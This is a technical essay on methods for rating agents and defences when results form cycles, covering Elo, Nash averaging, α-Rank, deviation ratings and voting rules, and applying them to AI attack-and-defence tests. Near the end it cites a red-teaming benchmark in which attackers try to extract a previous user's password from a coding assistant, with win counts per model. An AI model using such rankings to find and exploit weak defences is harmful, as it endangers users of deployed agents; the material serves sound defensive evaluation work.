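Elo ratings have the same problem when agents play each other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. Adding a second copy of C raises B's rating by 63 points and lowers A's by 63, because B now has two opponents it usually beats and A has two it usually loses to. Elo then predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, but B still wins only 10% of their games.

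Copies of an agent can distort Elo's predictions even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the population, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time.

### Calculating the ratings

For attackers and defenders, the method treats the table as a zero-sum game and finds the equilibrium mixtures, $\sigma_D^*$ for the defender and $\sigma_A^*$ for the attacker. Each defence's rating is its average result against the attacker's mixture, and each attack's rating is its average result against the defender's mixture:

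$$\text{rating}(d) = \sum_a \sigma_A^*(a)\, r(d,a), \qquad \text{rating}(a) = \sum_d \sigma_D^*(d)\, r(d,a).$$

A higher rating means a stronger attack or a weaker defence. The same applies when agents are tested on tasks, with the tasks in the role of attacks.

For agents that play each other, Balduzzi and colleagues use the table of log-odds $A_{ij}$. They imagine two players who each choose an agent, or a mixture of agents, and whose payoff is the log-odds of their choice winning. Both players have the same options, so the value of this game is zero. If $p^*$ is the equilibrium mixture, agent $i$'s rating is

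$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j^*.$$

No agent can have a positive rating, because if one did, a player could gain by switching to it. Agents in the mixture get exactly zero, and the others get zero or less. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture consists of that agent alone, and every other agent's rating is its log-odds of beating the best one.

A defence's Nash average doesn't limit how often an attacker can succeed against that defence alone. D1 is rated 45%, but A2 succeeds against it 80% of the time. To hold attackers to 45%, the defender still has to use the secret mixture of both defences.

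### When a table has several equilibria

Some tables have more than one equilibrium, and the ratings can depend on which one the tester uses. Here is an invented example with a strong and a weak defence:

| Attack success rate | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 50% | 50% |
| Weak defence | 60% | 90% |

The defender always uses the strong defence. Both attacks do equally well against it, so every mixture of A1 and A2 is an equilibrium strategy for the attacker. The strong defence's rating is 50% under every mixture, but the weak defence's rating could be anything from 60% to 90%.

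Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a mixture spreads its probabilities:

$$H(\sigma) = -\sum_a \sigma(a) \ln \sigma(a).$$

In a zero-sum game, any blend of two equilibrium mixtures is also an equilibrium mixture. Entropy has a single maximum over such a set, so the rule always selects exactly one equilibrium. Here it gives each attack a probability of 1/2, so the weak defence's rating is 75%.

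### Three properties

Balduzzi and colleagues present a theorem with three parts. The first is invariance, meaning that adding copies of an option leaves the ratings unchanged. Their proof shows that splitting an option's probability among its copies turns an equilibrium of the original table into an equilibrium of the larger one, and that merging the copies does the reverse. If the original table has only one equilibrium, merging the copies in any equilibrium of the larger table must produce it, so the ratings can't change.

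The proof has a gap when the original table has several equilibria, because after a copy is added, the maximum-entropy rule may select one that doesn't match its earlier choice. Suppose the tester adds an exact copy of A1 to the table with the strong and the weak defence. The most even mixture now gives each of the three attacks a probability of 1/3, and the weak defence's rating falls from 75% to (60 + 60 + 90)/3 = 70%, which violates invariance.

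The cause is that entropy treats copies as separate options. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose a replacement called affinity entropy, which takes the similarity of strategies into account. For exact copies, and with the settings of their experiments, it reduces to

$$1 - \sum_g P_g^2,$$

where $P_g$ is the total probability of a group $g$ of identical strategies. Choosing the equilibrium that maximizes this quantity gives A1 and its copy 1/2 in total, so the weak defence stays at 75%. Liu and colleagues designed affinity entropy for games that aren't zero-sum or have more than two players, but it also closes the gap here.

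The second property is continuity. If every measured log-odds is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, no agent has an advantage of more than $\epsilon$ against the mixture calculated from the measurements. But this limits only how far an opponent can beat the mixture. The weights and the ratings can still change suddenly, as Balduzzi and colleagues show with this table of log-odds for three agents:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1+\epsilon & -1+2\epsilon \\ -1-\epsilon & 0 & 1+\epsilon \\ 1-2\epsilon & -1-\epsilon & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

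At $\epsilon = 0$, the agents form a cycle in which agent 1 beats agent 2, agent 2 beats agent 3 and agent 3 beats agent 1, each 73% of the time. As $\epsilon$ grows, agent 3's advantage over agent 1 shrinks, and at $\epsilon = 1/2$ it disappears. Up to that point the equilibrium weights are $\frac{1+\epsilon}{3}$, $\frac{1-2\epsilon}{3}$ and $\frac{1+\epsilon}{3}$. Beyond it, agent 1 beats both of the others and gets all the weight:

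| $\epsilon$ | Weights of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Ratings of agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.25 | 42%, 17%, 42% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.49 | 49.7%, 0.7%, 49.7% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

Between the last two rows, agent 3's win rate against agent 1 falls from 50.5% to 49.5%. Agent 2's own results barely change, but its rating drops from zero (an even chance of winning) to −1.51 (an 18% chance). A tester would need about 40,000 games between agents 1 and 3 to be reasonably sure which is ahead, so agent 2's measured rating could easily be on the wrong side of the jump. Balduzzi and colleagues call their continuity property quite weak. They mention a smoother approximation to the equilibrium, but it isn't invariant to copies.

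The third property, interpretability, means that the method gives sensible answers in two simple cases. If the results are purely cyclic, so that every agent's average log-odds are zero, all agents get equal weight and equal ratings. If the results have no cyclic part, the best agent gets all the weight, and agents tied for best share it equally.

### Humans and programs on Atari games

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 players on 54 Atari games, a standard benchmark for learning programs at the time. The players included humans and a program that moved at random. Atari games award points on very different scales, so the researchers rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1.

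On a plain average, humans came eighth with 0.47, while the best program got 0.755. Under Nash averaging, humans and four programs tied for first with 0.354. Nash averaging put all the weight on five games: Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye, Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. In four of these, the average score across players was below 0.17.

The researchers concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans on Atari, and that the benchmark had too many games that suited programs. The tie is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because every player in an equilibrium mixture gets the same rating by construction. It does show that humans were still unusually good at some games that most programs played badly.

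The result is now mainly of historical interest. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer programs. Humans ranked 18th out of 20 on a plain average, but seventh under a newer rating that emphasizes games on which the best players differ.

### Ties and unused results

Nash averaging often produces ties between players and gives tasks zero weight. These outcomes are connected because, when a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, both sides' mixtures contain the same number of strategies. A tie between five players therefore normally means that only five tasks have nonzero weight.

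Lanctot and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets. They rated eight programs on 54 Atari games, and four programs tied for first based on only four of the games. Rainbow, one of the tied programs, had outscored each of the other seven on a majority of the games. On AgentBench, which tests language models as agents on eight tasks, GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. Nash averaging gave web shopping 86.5% of the weight and household tasks the rest, so GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

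Marris and colleagues argue that ties are informative. If different models are best at different tasks, nobody can rank them without assuming which tasks matter more, so a fair rating should group them together. This argument is reasonable for models with different strengths, but less convincing for GPT-4, which lost its lead because of one task out of eight. A tie also doesn't help a developer who can ship only one defence. D1 and D2 tie under Nash averaging, although D2 is the better choice because its worst result is lower.

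Giving most tasks no weight also makes the ratings noisier. If every score had an independent error of the same size, a plain average over 54 games would reduce the error by a factor of about seven, while the five unequal weights in the 2018 analysis would reduce it by only two. In a test of defences, the equilibrium also tends to give more weight to attacks whose success rates came out too high by chance, which makes the defences look worse than they are.

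How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. In a test of general ability, nobody is choosing tasks to make the agent fail, so discarding six of AgentBench's eight tasks, as Nash averaging did, wastes useful information. But real attackers choose their attacks and have no reason to use ones that work badly, so a defence shouldn't get a better rating because the tester added 50 attacks that are easy to stop.

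### Should copies count?

Lanctot and colleagues also object to making the evaluation invariant to copies of a task, because a tester then can't give a task more weight by including it more often. They prefer to treat tasks as voters that rank the agents. Ten tasks that produce the same ranking should then count as ten votes, but adding copies of an agent shouldn't change which agent wins.

Liu and colleagues reply that protection against copied candidates isn't enough when anybody can submit test cases. They demonstrated this with 17 language models and 500 prompts, using a three-player extension of Nash averaging in which one player chooses a prompt and the other two choose models. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo ranking had fallen sharply after 250 copies, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500 copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro was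 also the judge, so its first place may reflect a preference for its own answers, but that doesn't explain why the copies lowered its Elo ranking and not its equilibrium ranking.

Both sides are right about different kinds of test. If 60 of every 100 attacks on a deployed agent use A1, the repetition reflects the actual risk, and a tester estimating next month's losses should keep it. If an automated attacker happened to generate 60 versions of A1, the number reflects how the tool works and shouldn't affect the rating.

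A tester who uses Nash averaging can still mark an attack as important by changing the payoffs, but this can lower that attack's weight. Suppose that a successful A2 does twice as much harm as a successful A1. Doubling the A2 column gives expected harms of 10 and 160 for D1, and 70 and 40 for D2. The equilibrium weight of A2 then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because the defender now uses D2 more often and D2 is good at stopping A2. The ratings still reflect the extra harm, rising from 45 to 60 for both defences. But as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge, users of the method cannot set the weights directly, and they may have good reasons to disagree with them.

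### Near-copies

The invariance theorem covers only exact copies, and two versions of an attack rarely have exactly the same success rates. Suppose the reworded A1 succeeds 12% of the time against D1 instead of 10%, and still 70% against D2. The attacker then drops the original A1 and uses the new version about 51% of the time, but both defences' ratings rise only from 45% to 45.4%.

This stability is partly guaranteed. If a near-copy's success rates all differ from the original's by at most $\epsilon$, adding it changes the value of the game by at most $\epsilon$, and every defence in the equilibrium mixture has a rating equal to that value. The ratings of defences outside the mixture can change by more. In the table with the strong and the weak defence, suppose we add a near-copy of A1 that succeeds 50.1% of the time against the strong defence and 60% against the weak one. The attacker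 then always uses the near-copy, and the weak defence's rating falls from 75% to 60%.

To test near-copies, Liu and colleagues added up to 1,000 of the prompts chosen against Gemini 1.5 Pro, with small random changes to the payoffs. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, while the Elo rankings became steadily more distorted. Research on elections has found something similar. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that guarantees about identical candidates generally don't extend to nearly identical ones, but in real data two voting rules often handled them well, especially when the candidates were very similar.

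Near-copies can also make a ranking less accurate when the number of measurements is limited. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares methods for deciding what to measure next. In its experiments, adding eight near-copies to a set of eight agents generally increased the error in ranking the original eight. A rating formula that is invariant to copies can't fix this, so removing obvious copies before testing is still worthwhile.

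### Who was in the table

Nash averaging weights tasks according to which agents are tested, and agents according to which tasks are used, so adding a few strong agents can change both sets of weights. When Lanctot and colleagues added human results and a random player to their eight Atari programs, humans replaced one of the four programs tied for first. Four games had positive weight before the addition and four after, but only Breakout was in both groups. Some of the change may have come from rescaling, because a new lowest or highest score changes the scale for the whole game. Attack success rates don't need rescaling, so tests of defences that use them avoid this problem.

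The ratings in the running example also depend on which attacks the tester knows. Once the tester adds A3, the newly discovered attack from the discussion of empirical games, the attacker's best mixture uses A1 one third of the time, A3 two thirds, and A2 not at all. Both defences' ratings rise from 45% to about 63%. Invariance keeps copies of known attacks from changing the ratings, but it doesn't correct for attacks missing from the set. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this limit and recommend testing a diverse set of agents.

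A single equilibrium can also hide differences between uses. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) calculated separate equilibria for different groups of prompts, using 17,480 human comparisons of 15 language models. DeepSeek R1 had no weight in one group and all the weight in another. A developer whose agent reads email and writes code should probably make a separate table for each job, because an attack that matters for one may be irrelevant to the other.

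### Attackers with other aims

Nash averaging assumes a zero-sum game, but real attackers also have costs. Suppose a success is worth 100 to the attacker and each attempt at A2 costs 75, while A1 is free. Against D1, A2 earns an average of 80 − 75 = 5 per attempt and A1 earns 10. Against D2, A2 loses 55 and A1 earns 70. This attacker always uses A1, which succeeds 10% of the time against D1 and 70% against D2, yet Nash averaging gives the two defences the same score.

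*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that its model of network attacks is effectively zero-sum only when attacking costs nothing and the defender's losses are a fixed multiple of the attacker's gains. Few real attacks meet both conditions. A tester can drop the zero-sum assumption by giving each side its own payoff table, as *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) does. But different equilibria can then have different values, and the maximum-entropy rule no longer guarantees that adding copies leaves the results unchanged.

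Liu and colleagues show this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −12. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. In the third, which has the greatest entropy, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. If each driver gets a second, identical option to go straight, the third equilibrium becomes the one with the least entropy, so the rule gives a different equilibrium and the ratings change.

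The zero-sum assumption has one advantage for a defender who knows little about the attackers. The secret mixture of D1 and D2 limits A1 and A2 to a 45% success rate per attempt, whatever the attacker wants and whatever the attacks cost. Attackers who use only the tested attacks may succeed less often than this, but not more often. The separate ratings of D1 and D2 have no such guarantee, because they assume that attackers use A1 and A2 equally often.

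## Other ways to rate agents when results contain cycles

Nash averaging handles cycles, but only in two-player zero-sum games. Researchers have since proposed rules without these restrictions, which also measure different things. One scores a strategy by how long adapting players would keep using it. Another scores it by how much a player would lose by always using it. A third counts the tasks on which one agent beats another.

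### α-Rank: how long a strategy survives

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a response graph. Each node is a combination of one strategy per player, such as D1 against A1. An arrow leads from one combination to another if only one player has switched strategies and that player does at least as well as before. In the running example, the arrows lead from D1 against A1 to D1 against A2, D2 against A2, D2 against A1, and back to the start.

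The method then imagines a population of $m$ individuals in each role, all using the same strategy. Occasionally one individual tries something new, and the others may copy it. The new strategy either takes over its population or dies out before anybody tries another. If it changes that player's payoff by $\Delta$, it takes over with probability

$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

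or $1/m$ if $\Delta$ is zero. The ranking intensity, $\alpha$, controls how strongly payoffs affect copying. At zero, payoffs have no effect. At high values, better strategies almost always take over and worse ones almost never do.

This produces a random walk over the combinations. A strategy's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends at combinations that include it.

In the running example, each pairing allows two changes, a new defence or a new attack, and exactly one of them is an improvement. At high $\alpha$, the walk therefore follows the arrow half the time and otherwise stays where it is. Because this holds at all four pairings, the walk spends a quarter of its time at each, and D1 and D2 score 50% each. The equilibrium mixture instead uses D1 with probability 5/12.

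The scores differ at lower values of $\alpha$. With success rates as fractions, $\alpha = 1$ and populations of 50, D2 scores 53% and D1 47%. The walk spends longer at D2 against A2 because attackers gain least by switching away from it. Omidshafiei and colleagues found the same pattern in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium uses rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. Paper scored highest at intermediate values of $\alpha$, but all three options scored a third at high values. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing, so the final scores depend on which way each arrow points and not on how much a player gains by following it.

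That can hide a large difference between defences. Suppose the developer improves D2 so that A1's success rate against it falls from 70% to 21%. That is now the highest rate attackers can get against D2, compared with 80% against D1. But A1 is still slightly better than A2 against D2, so every arrow still points the same way and α-Rank still gives each defence 50%. The equilibrium mixture would use D2 in 70 of every 71 sessions.

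Omidshafiei and colleagues would probably accept this, because they intend α-Rank to describe what adapting players do, not to recommend a strategy. But a developer deciding what to ship needs a recommendation.

### Where adapting players end up

Many response graphs contain a group of combinations that has no arrows leading out and in which every combination can be reached from every other by following arrows. Players who only make improvements can't leave the group once they enter it. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the random walk inside the group a Markov–Conley chain. If the group contains only one combination, that combination is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

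If a game has several of these groups, where the players end up may depend on where they start. To avoid this, α-Rank keeps $\alpha$ finite, so the walk occasionally takes a step that makes a player worse off. The walk can then get from any group to any other, which makes its long-run distribution unique.

The theory behind α-Rank connects these groups to replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which successful strategies gradually spread. Researchers had conjectured that each group corresponds to exactly one set of states where those dynamics settle. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) shows that this is not true of all games, or even of all two-player games. The correspondence does hold for zero-sum games, and *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that each of these games has only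 one group.

α-Rank therefore has its firmest basis in zero-sum games, although its main advantage over Nash averaging is that it also works elsewhere. Even in zero-sum games, the theory may say very little about where players end up. In the running example, the group contains all four pairings, so it rules out nothing.

α-Rank is more informative when some strategies disappear. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it to seven versions of AlphaGo, and the complete version got the whole score. There were no cycles, because the cycle that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed also involved Zen, an outside program. Among 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero, the most-trained one came first with 39%, but a snapshot from 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. In a simulated soccer game with many cycles, six of ten agents survived.

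However, copies of an agent can change the scores. If a tester adds an exact copy of A1 to the running example, attackers facing D2 with A2 can improve in two ways instead of one, so the walk leaves that pairing twice as fast. D1's score then rises from 50% to 57%. With more copies it approaches two thirds, even though the copies give attackers no new abilities.

### When the results are noisy or missing

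Since the direction of the arrows is all that matters at high $\alpha$, a tester needs enough runs to get every direction right. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculate how many are enough. For attack success rates, their bound on the number of runs per combination becomes

$$n > \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2SK}{\delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is now the smallest payoff difference that any single switch makes, $S$ is the number of combinations, $K$ is the number of players and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of an error. In the running example, the smallest difference is 50 points, so 47 runs per pairing are enough to be 95% sure. With the improved D2, the smallest difference is one point and the bound rises to about 115,000 runs.

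Getting that one direction wrong would raise D2's score from 50% to 100%. This would happen if the tester measured A1's success rate against the improved D2 as 19% instead of 21%, because attackers facing D2 would then appear to have no reason to switch away from A2.

Testers rarely know the smallest difference in advance, so Rowland and colleagues also propose an adaptive method. It keeps testing two combinations until their confidence intervals no longer overlap, then moves on. In a soccer game with ten agents, which required 900 comparisons, the stricter versions of the method used up their budget of 100,000 games. In simpler tests, versions with looser confidence intervals needed roughly a tenth as many games and still made fairly few errors. No method of this kind is guaranteed to finish if two payoffs are exactly equal, so it could run forever on a table that contains an exact copy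 of an attack.

A tester who can't do more runs can at least report the uncertainty. Rowland and colleagues show how to calculate the highest and lowest α-Rank scores consistent with the confidence intervals on the payoffs. They made only a preliminary attempt to estimate the results of untested combinations from those of tested ones.

Researchers still use α-Rank. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to rank 16 algorithms within each of a large set of games, with at least 100 matches per pair in two-player games. With only 100 matches, some arrows between similar algorithms may point in the wrong direction.

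### Deviation ratings: what a player loses by always using a strategy

Extending Nash averaging to more players is difficult because Nash equilibria become hard to compute, and a game may have several with different payoffs. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) instead uses correlated equilibria, which are easier to compute. In one version, the coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution and tells each player which strategy to use. The players must decide before the draw whether to follow the mediator. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by refusing and using a fixed strategy instead.

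The 2022 method rates each strategy by its average payoff when the mediator recommends it. This gives strategies in a cycle similar ratings, but adding a copy of a strategy can still change which equilibrium the method chooses, and therefore the ratings. Marris and colleagues solved this in their 2025 paper on deviation ratings by choosing the ratings directly instead of first choosing an equilibrium.

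Write $\sigma(s)$ for the probability that the mediator draws combination $s$, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The deviation rating of a strategy $t$ is what player $i$ would gain by ignoring the mediator and always using $t$:

$$\text{rating}_i(t) = \sum_s \sigma(s)\, u_i(t, s_{-i}) \;-\; \sum_s \sigma(s)\, u_i(s).$$

Here $s_{-i}$ is the other players' part of the combination. At an equilibrium, the rating is never positive. A rating of zero means the strategy does as well as following the mediator, and a rating of −40 means it does 40 points worse.

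Many equilibria may exist, so the method narrows them down in steps:

1. Find the distributions that make the largest of all the deviation gains as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that reach this limit.
3. Do the same for the remaining strategies, and continue until every strategy has a rating.

Each step solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, and fixes at least one rating. The final ratings are unique even if several distributions produce them.

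Adding a copy of a strategy leaves the ratings unchanged because the copy adds a condition that the equilibrium already had to satisfy and gives the mediator a new way to divide the same probability. The possible deviation gains stay the same, so the method selects the same gains. This argument works for any number of players and doesn't need a zero-sum game. Marris and colleagues also prove that if a new strategy is a mixture of old ones, its rating is the same mixture of their ratings.

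In the running example, D1, D2, A1 and A2 all get zero, so the two defences tie, as they do under Nash averaging. The two methods differ only by a constant in two-player zero-sum games, according to Marris and colleagues, though this isn't quite right when a game has several equilibria. In the earlier table, both attacks succeed 50% of the time against the strong defence, while A1 succeeds 60% and A2 90% of the time against the weak one. Nash averaging rates the weak defence at 75%, or 70% if a copy of A1 is added. Its deviation rating is −40 points, equivalent to 90%, with or without the copy.

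The difference arises because the deviation rating minimises the weak defence's gain, which means assuming that attackers always use A2. This caution is probably an advantage in a security test.

### Ties, benchmarks and simulated progress

Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same option. They biased the payoffs and added the equilibrium mixture as a fourth option. A plain average put rock first and the equilibrium mixture third, although the mixture was the only option that an opponent couldn't exploit. Deviation ratings rated all four equally. When they filled the population with strategies close to paper, the plain average favoured scissors, while the deviation ratings remained equal.

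They also rated language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. Two players each chose a model, and a third chose a task. Each model player's payoff was its model's score on the task minus the other model's. The task player's payoff was the absolute difference between the two scores, so it preferred tasks that separated the models. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, each because of a different task. Claude, for example, was good at generating code, and Gemini at summarizing.

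The researchers also tested whether the ratings could guide development. They started with eight random policies per player, repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, and measured how close the population came to an equilibrium of the full game. Using either the plain average or the deviation ratings brought the population closer in a zero-sum game, but only the deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one game of each kind, and random replacement is a crude model of how developers improve agents.

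### Two models and a prompt

Liu and colleagues rated language models on prompts using a similar three-player game, with a king, a rebel and a prompt player. The king and the rebel each choose a model, and a judge compares the two models' answers. The king's payoff ranges from −1 for a clear loss to 1 for a clear win. The rebel gets the negative of the king's payoff, except that it gets −1 if it chooses the same model as the king. The prompt player gets the absolute value of the king's payoff, which rewards it for choosing prompts that separate the models.

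A model's rating is how much the king would gain by always choosing that model instead of following the equilibrium. The researchers select one Nash equilibrium by starting with players who choose almost at random and gradually making them more responsive to payoffs. They set the starting point with affinity entropy, their measure that treats copies of a strategy as one strategy, so that copies don't affect where the players start.

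Before the researchers added the copied prompts that lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's Elo ranking, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. A version based on coarse correlated equilibria tied GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro for first. When the researchers replaced affinity entropy with ordinary entropy, copies changed the rankings, so using an equilibrium does not by itself prevent copies from affecting a ranking.

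Elo's sensitivity to repeated prompts may also affect which models developers build. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who always release the model with the highest rating. Under Elo, new models specialized more and more in whichever skill the prompts tested most often. Adding prompts that separated the average pair of models increased this specialization. Under the equilibrium ratings, the models kept improving across all the skills.

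The method needs a lot of data. Comparing every pair of 17 models eight times on each of 500 prompts takes 544,000 judgments. The researchers say it can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that larger numbers would be difficult.

The prompt player is also a poor model of an attacker. An attack that always succeeds against every defence doesn't separate the defences, so the prompt player gains nothing by choosing it. A security ranking built this way would ignore the most dangerous attack in the table. The LiveBench version of deviation ratings has the same limitation, but a tester can avoid it by calculating deviation ratings directly from attack success rates.

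### Each task as a voter

Lanctot and colleagues apply methods from elections. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and they combine the rankings with a voting rule. In the running example, A1 votes for D1 and A2 votes for D2.

The main advantage of voting is that scores on different tasks don't need a common scale. The eight programs compared on Atari games all scored below −10,000 in a skiing game. Without rescaling, Nash averaging would have put all the weight on that game. A vote uses only the order of the programs within each game, so rescaling doesn't change the result.

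Some rules always choose the Condorcet winner, an agent that beats each other agent on a majority of tasks, if one exists. Other rules guarantee population consistency, meaning an agent that wins on each of two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set. No deterministic rule can guarantee both. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method choose Condorcet winners and are unaffected by copies of an agent, but they lack population consistency. Borda, which awards points for each place in the rankings, has population consistency but neither of the other properties.

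Maximal lotteries have all three because they return probabilities instead of a single winner. Let $M_{xy}$ be the number of tasks that rank agent $x$ above agent $y$, minus the number that rank $y$ above $x$. A maximal lottery is a mixture $p$ of agents that no other mixture $q$ beats:

$$p^{\top} M q \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q.$$

A maximal lottery is the equilibrium strategy of a zero-sum game in which each player picks an agent and scores its margin of votes over the other player's agent. Suppose three attacks each rank three defences from best to worst. The first ranks them D1, D2, D3, the second D2, D3, D1, and the third D3, D1, D2. Then D1 beats D2, D2 beats D3 and D3 beats D1, each by two votes to one. The maximal lottery gives each defence a probability of one third.

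All nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried on the Atari data ranked the program Rainbow first, whereas Nash averaging had produced a four-way tie. The nine rankings differed only in the position of one program, A3C. The order of the original eight programs stayed almost the same when the researchers added human results and a random player.

The researchers then tested whether voting methods could predict results, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and form alliances. Each game counted as one vote. They ranked players from 28,049 games and predicted the order of finish in the other 3,000, repeating this with 50 random splits. Copeland's method, which counts how many opponents each player beats by majority, had the lowest error and did significantly better than Elo, while Borda did significantly worse than Elo.

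Voting ignores how large each difference is, which is a serious problem for security. Suppose three attacks succeed 10%, 10% and 80% of the time against one defence, and 11%, 11% and 20% against another. The first defence wins by two votes to one, but an attacker who can choose the best attack will succeed against it 80% of the time. Including copies of an attack also gives it extra votes.

Elo, the simplest rule, may be the best when data are scarce. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* compared methods by how quickly they approached the correct ranking and found Elo consistently reliable. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which adjusts ratings to reduce disagreements with the tasks' rankings, did about as well as Elo on artificial data and significantly better on Atari. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses Soft Condorcet Optimization to combine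 its α-Rank results across games.

However, each task's ranking in the artificial data was a random variation on a single true ranking. This favours methods that look for a single ranking, so the result can't show that Elo is reliable for data with many cycles.

### Choosing a rule for attackers and defenders

| Rule | Input needed | Agents in a cycle | Effect of copies | More than two players | Unique result | Cost |
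|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Wins and losses | Can't represent the cycle | Can change ratings | Only by splitting games into pairs | Yes, for a fixed schedule | Low |
| Nash averaging | Zero-sum payoffs on a common scale | Tie if the equilibrium uses them | None if the equilibrium is unique | No | Yes, with the maximum-entropy rule | Moderate |
| α-Rank | Every player's payoff for every combination | Share the score | Can change scores | Yes | Yes, at finite $\alpha$ | Grows with the cube of the number of combinations |
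| Deviation ratings | Every player's payoff for every combination | Often tie | None | Yes | Yes | A series of linear programs |
| King, rebel and prompt | A judgment for every prompt and pair of models | Rated against an equilibrium | None for exact copies | Yes | In almost all games | High, and approximate for Nash equilibria |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Each task's ranking | Ordered by the strength of the majorities | None for agents, but copied tasks add votes | Yes | Yes, apart from ties | Grows with the cube of the number of agents |
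| Maximal lotteries | Vote margins between pairs | Share the probability | None for agents, but copied tasks add votes | Yes | Not always | One linear program |

The computation estimates exclude the tests themselves, which usually take far more computation than the ratings. For rules that need results for every combination of players, each additional player in a game multiplies the size of the table. A full table for the 52,958 players in the Diplomacy data would have more than $10^{32}$ entries.

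A developer who can ship only one defence needs only the highest attack success rate in each row, not any of these rules. In the running example, this favours D2. If the developer can instead choose between defences secretly for each session, they should use the equilibrium mixture itself.

Deviation ratings suit tables in which attackers have their own costs or more than two parties take part. A coarse correlated equilibrium can describe real attackers and defenders even though they have no mediator. According to the 2022 paper, if every player's average regret falls to zero as they learn, their average play converges to such an equilibrium.

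α-Rank is useful for a different purpose, predicting which pairings will keep recurring while both sides adapt. Voting can help a developer combine measures with no common scale, such as money lost and tasks completed, but it shouldn't replace the worst-case rate.

All of these rules only reweight measured results. With only A1 and A2 in the table, α-Rank, deviation ratings and a majority vote all tie D1 and D2. When the tester adds A3, which succeeds 90% of the time against D1 and 60% against D2, D2 leads by 57% to 43% under α-Rank and by two votes to one in the majority vote. The deviation ratings still tie, even though the attack success rate at equilibrium has risen from 45% to about 63%.

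## Which test protocols give stable rankings

Whether a ranking of defences lasts depends at least as much on the test protocol as on the rating rule. The protocol is how the tester collects the results, including which attackers take part, how many attempts they get and whether they can study each defence first.

### Five kinds of stability

A ranking is stable under a change if the defences stay in the same order. Five changes matter most here:

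- Repeated sampling: the tester runs the same test again with new random draws.
- Added copies: somebody adds near-duplicates of an attack, a test case or a defence.
- New attackers: attackers join who took no part in the original test.
- Larger budgets: attackers get more attempts, more computing power or more freedom.
- Retrained defenders: the developer trains the same defence again from a new random start, or updates it.

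Repeating the sampling or adding copies doesn't make any defence stronger or weaker, so if either changes the ranking, the test is flawed. New attackers, larger budgets and retraining can change how well a defence performs, and the ranking should change if a new attacker beats the leading defence. A ranking that stays the same under these changes supports a broader claim than one that hasn't been tested under them.

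A ranking can also be stable because the test is too weak. For example, the fixed template left every defence on GPT-5 Mini tied at 0%.

Adding copies of a scenario to a benchmark can change how models rank. In the 21-scenario benchmark by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 25 of 315 battles against Claude Opus 4.6, 30 against GPT-5.4 and 53 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and the attacker tries to get it. Attackers won 9 of 15 of these battles against Opus but only 1 of 15 against each of the others. One more scenario with the same results would have put Opus behind GPT-5.4, and four more would have put it last.

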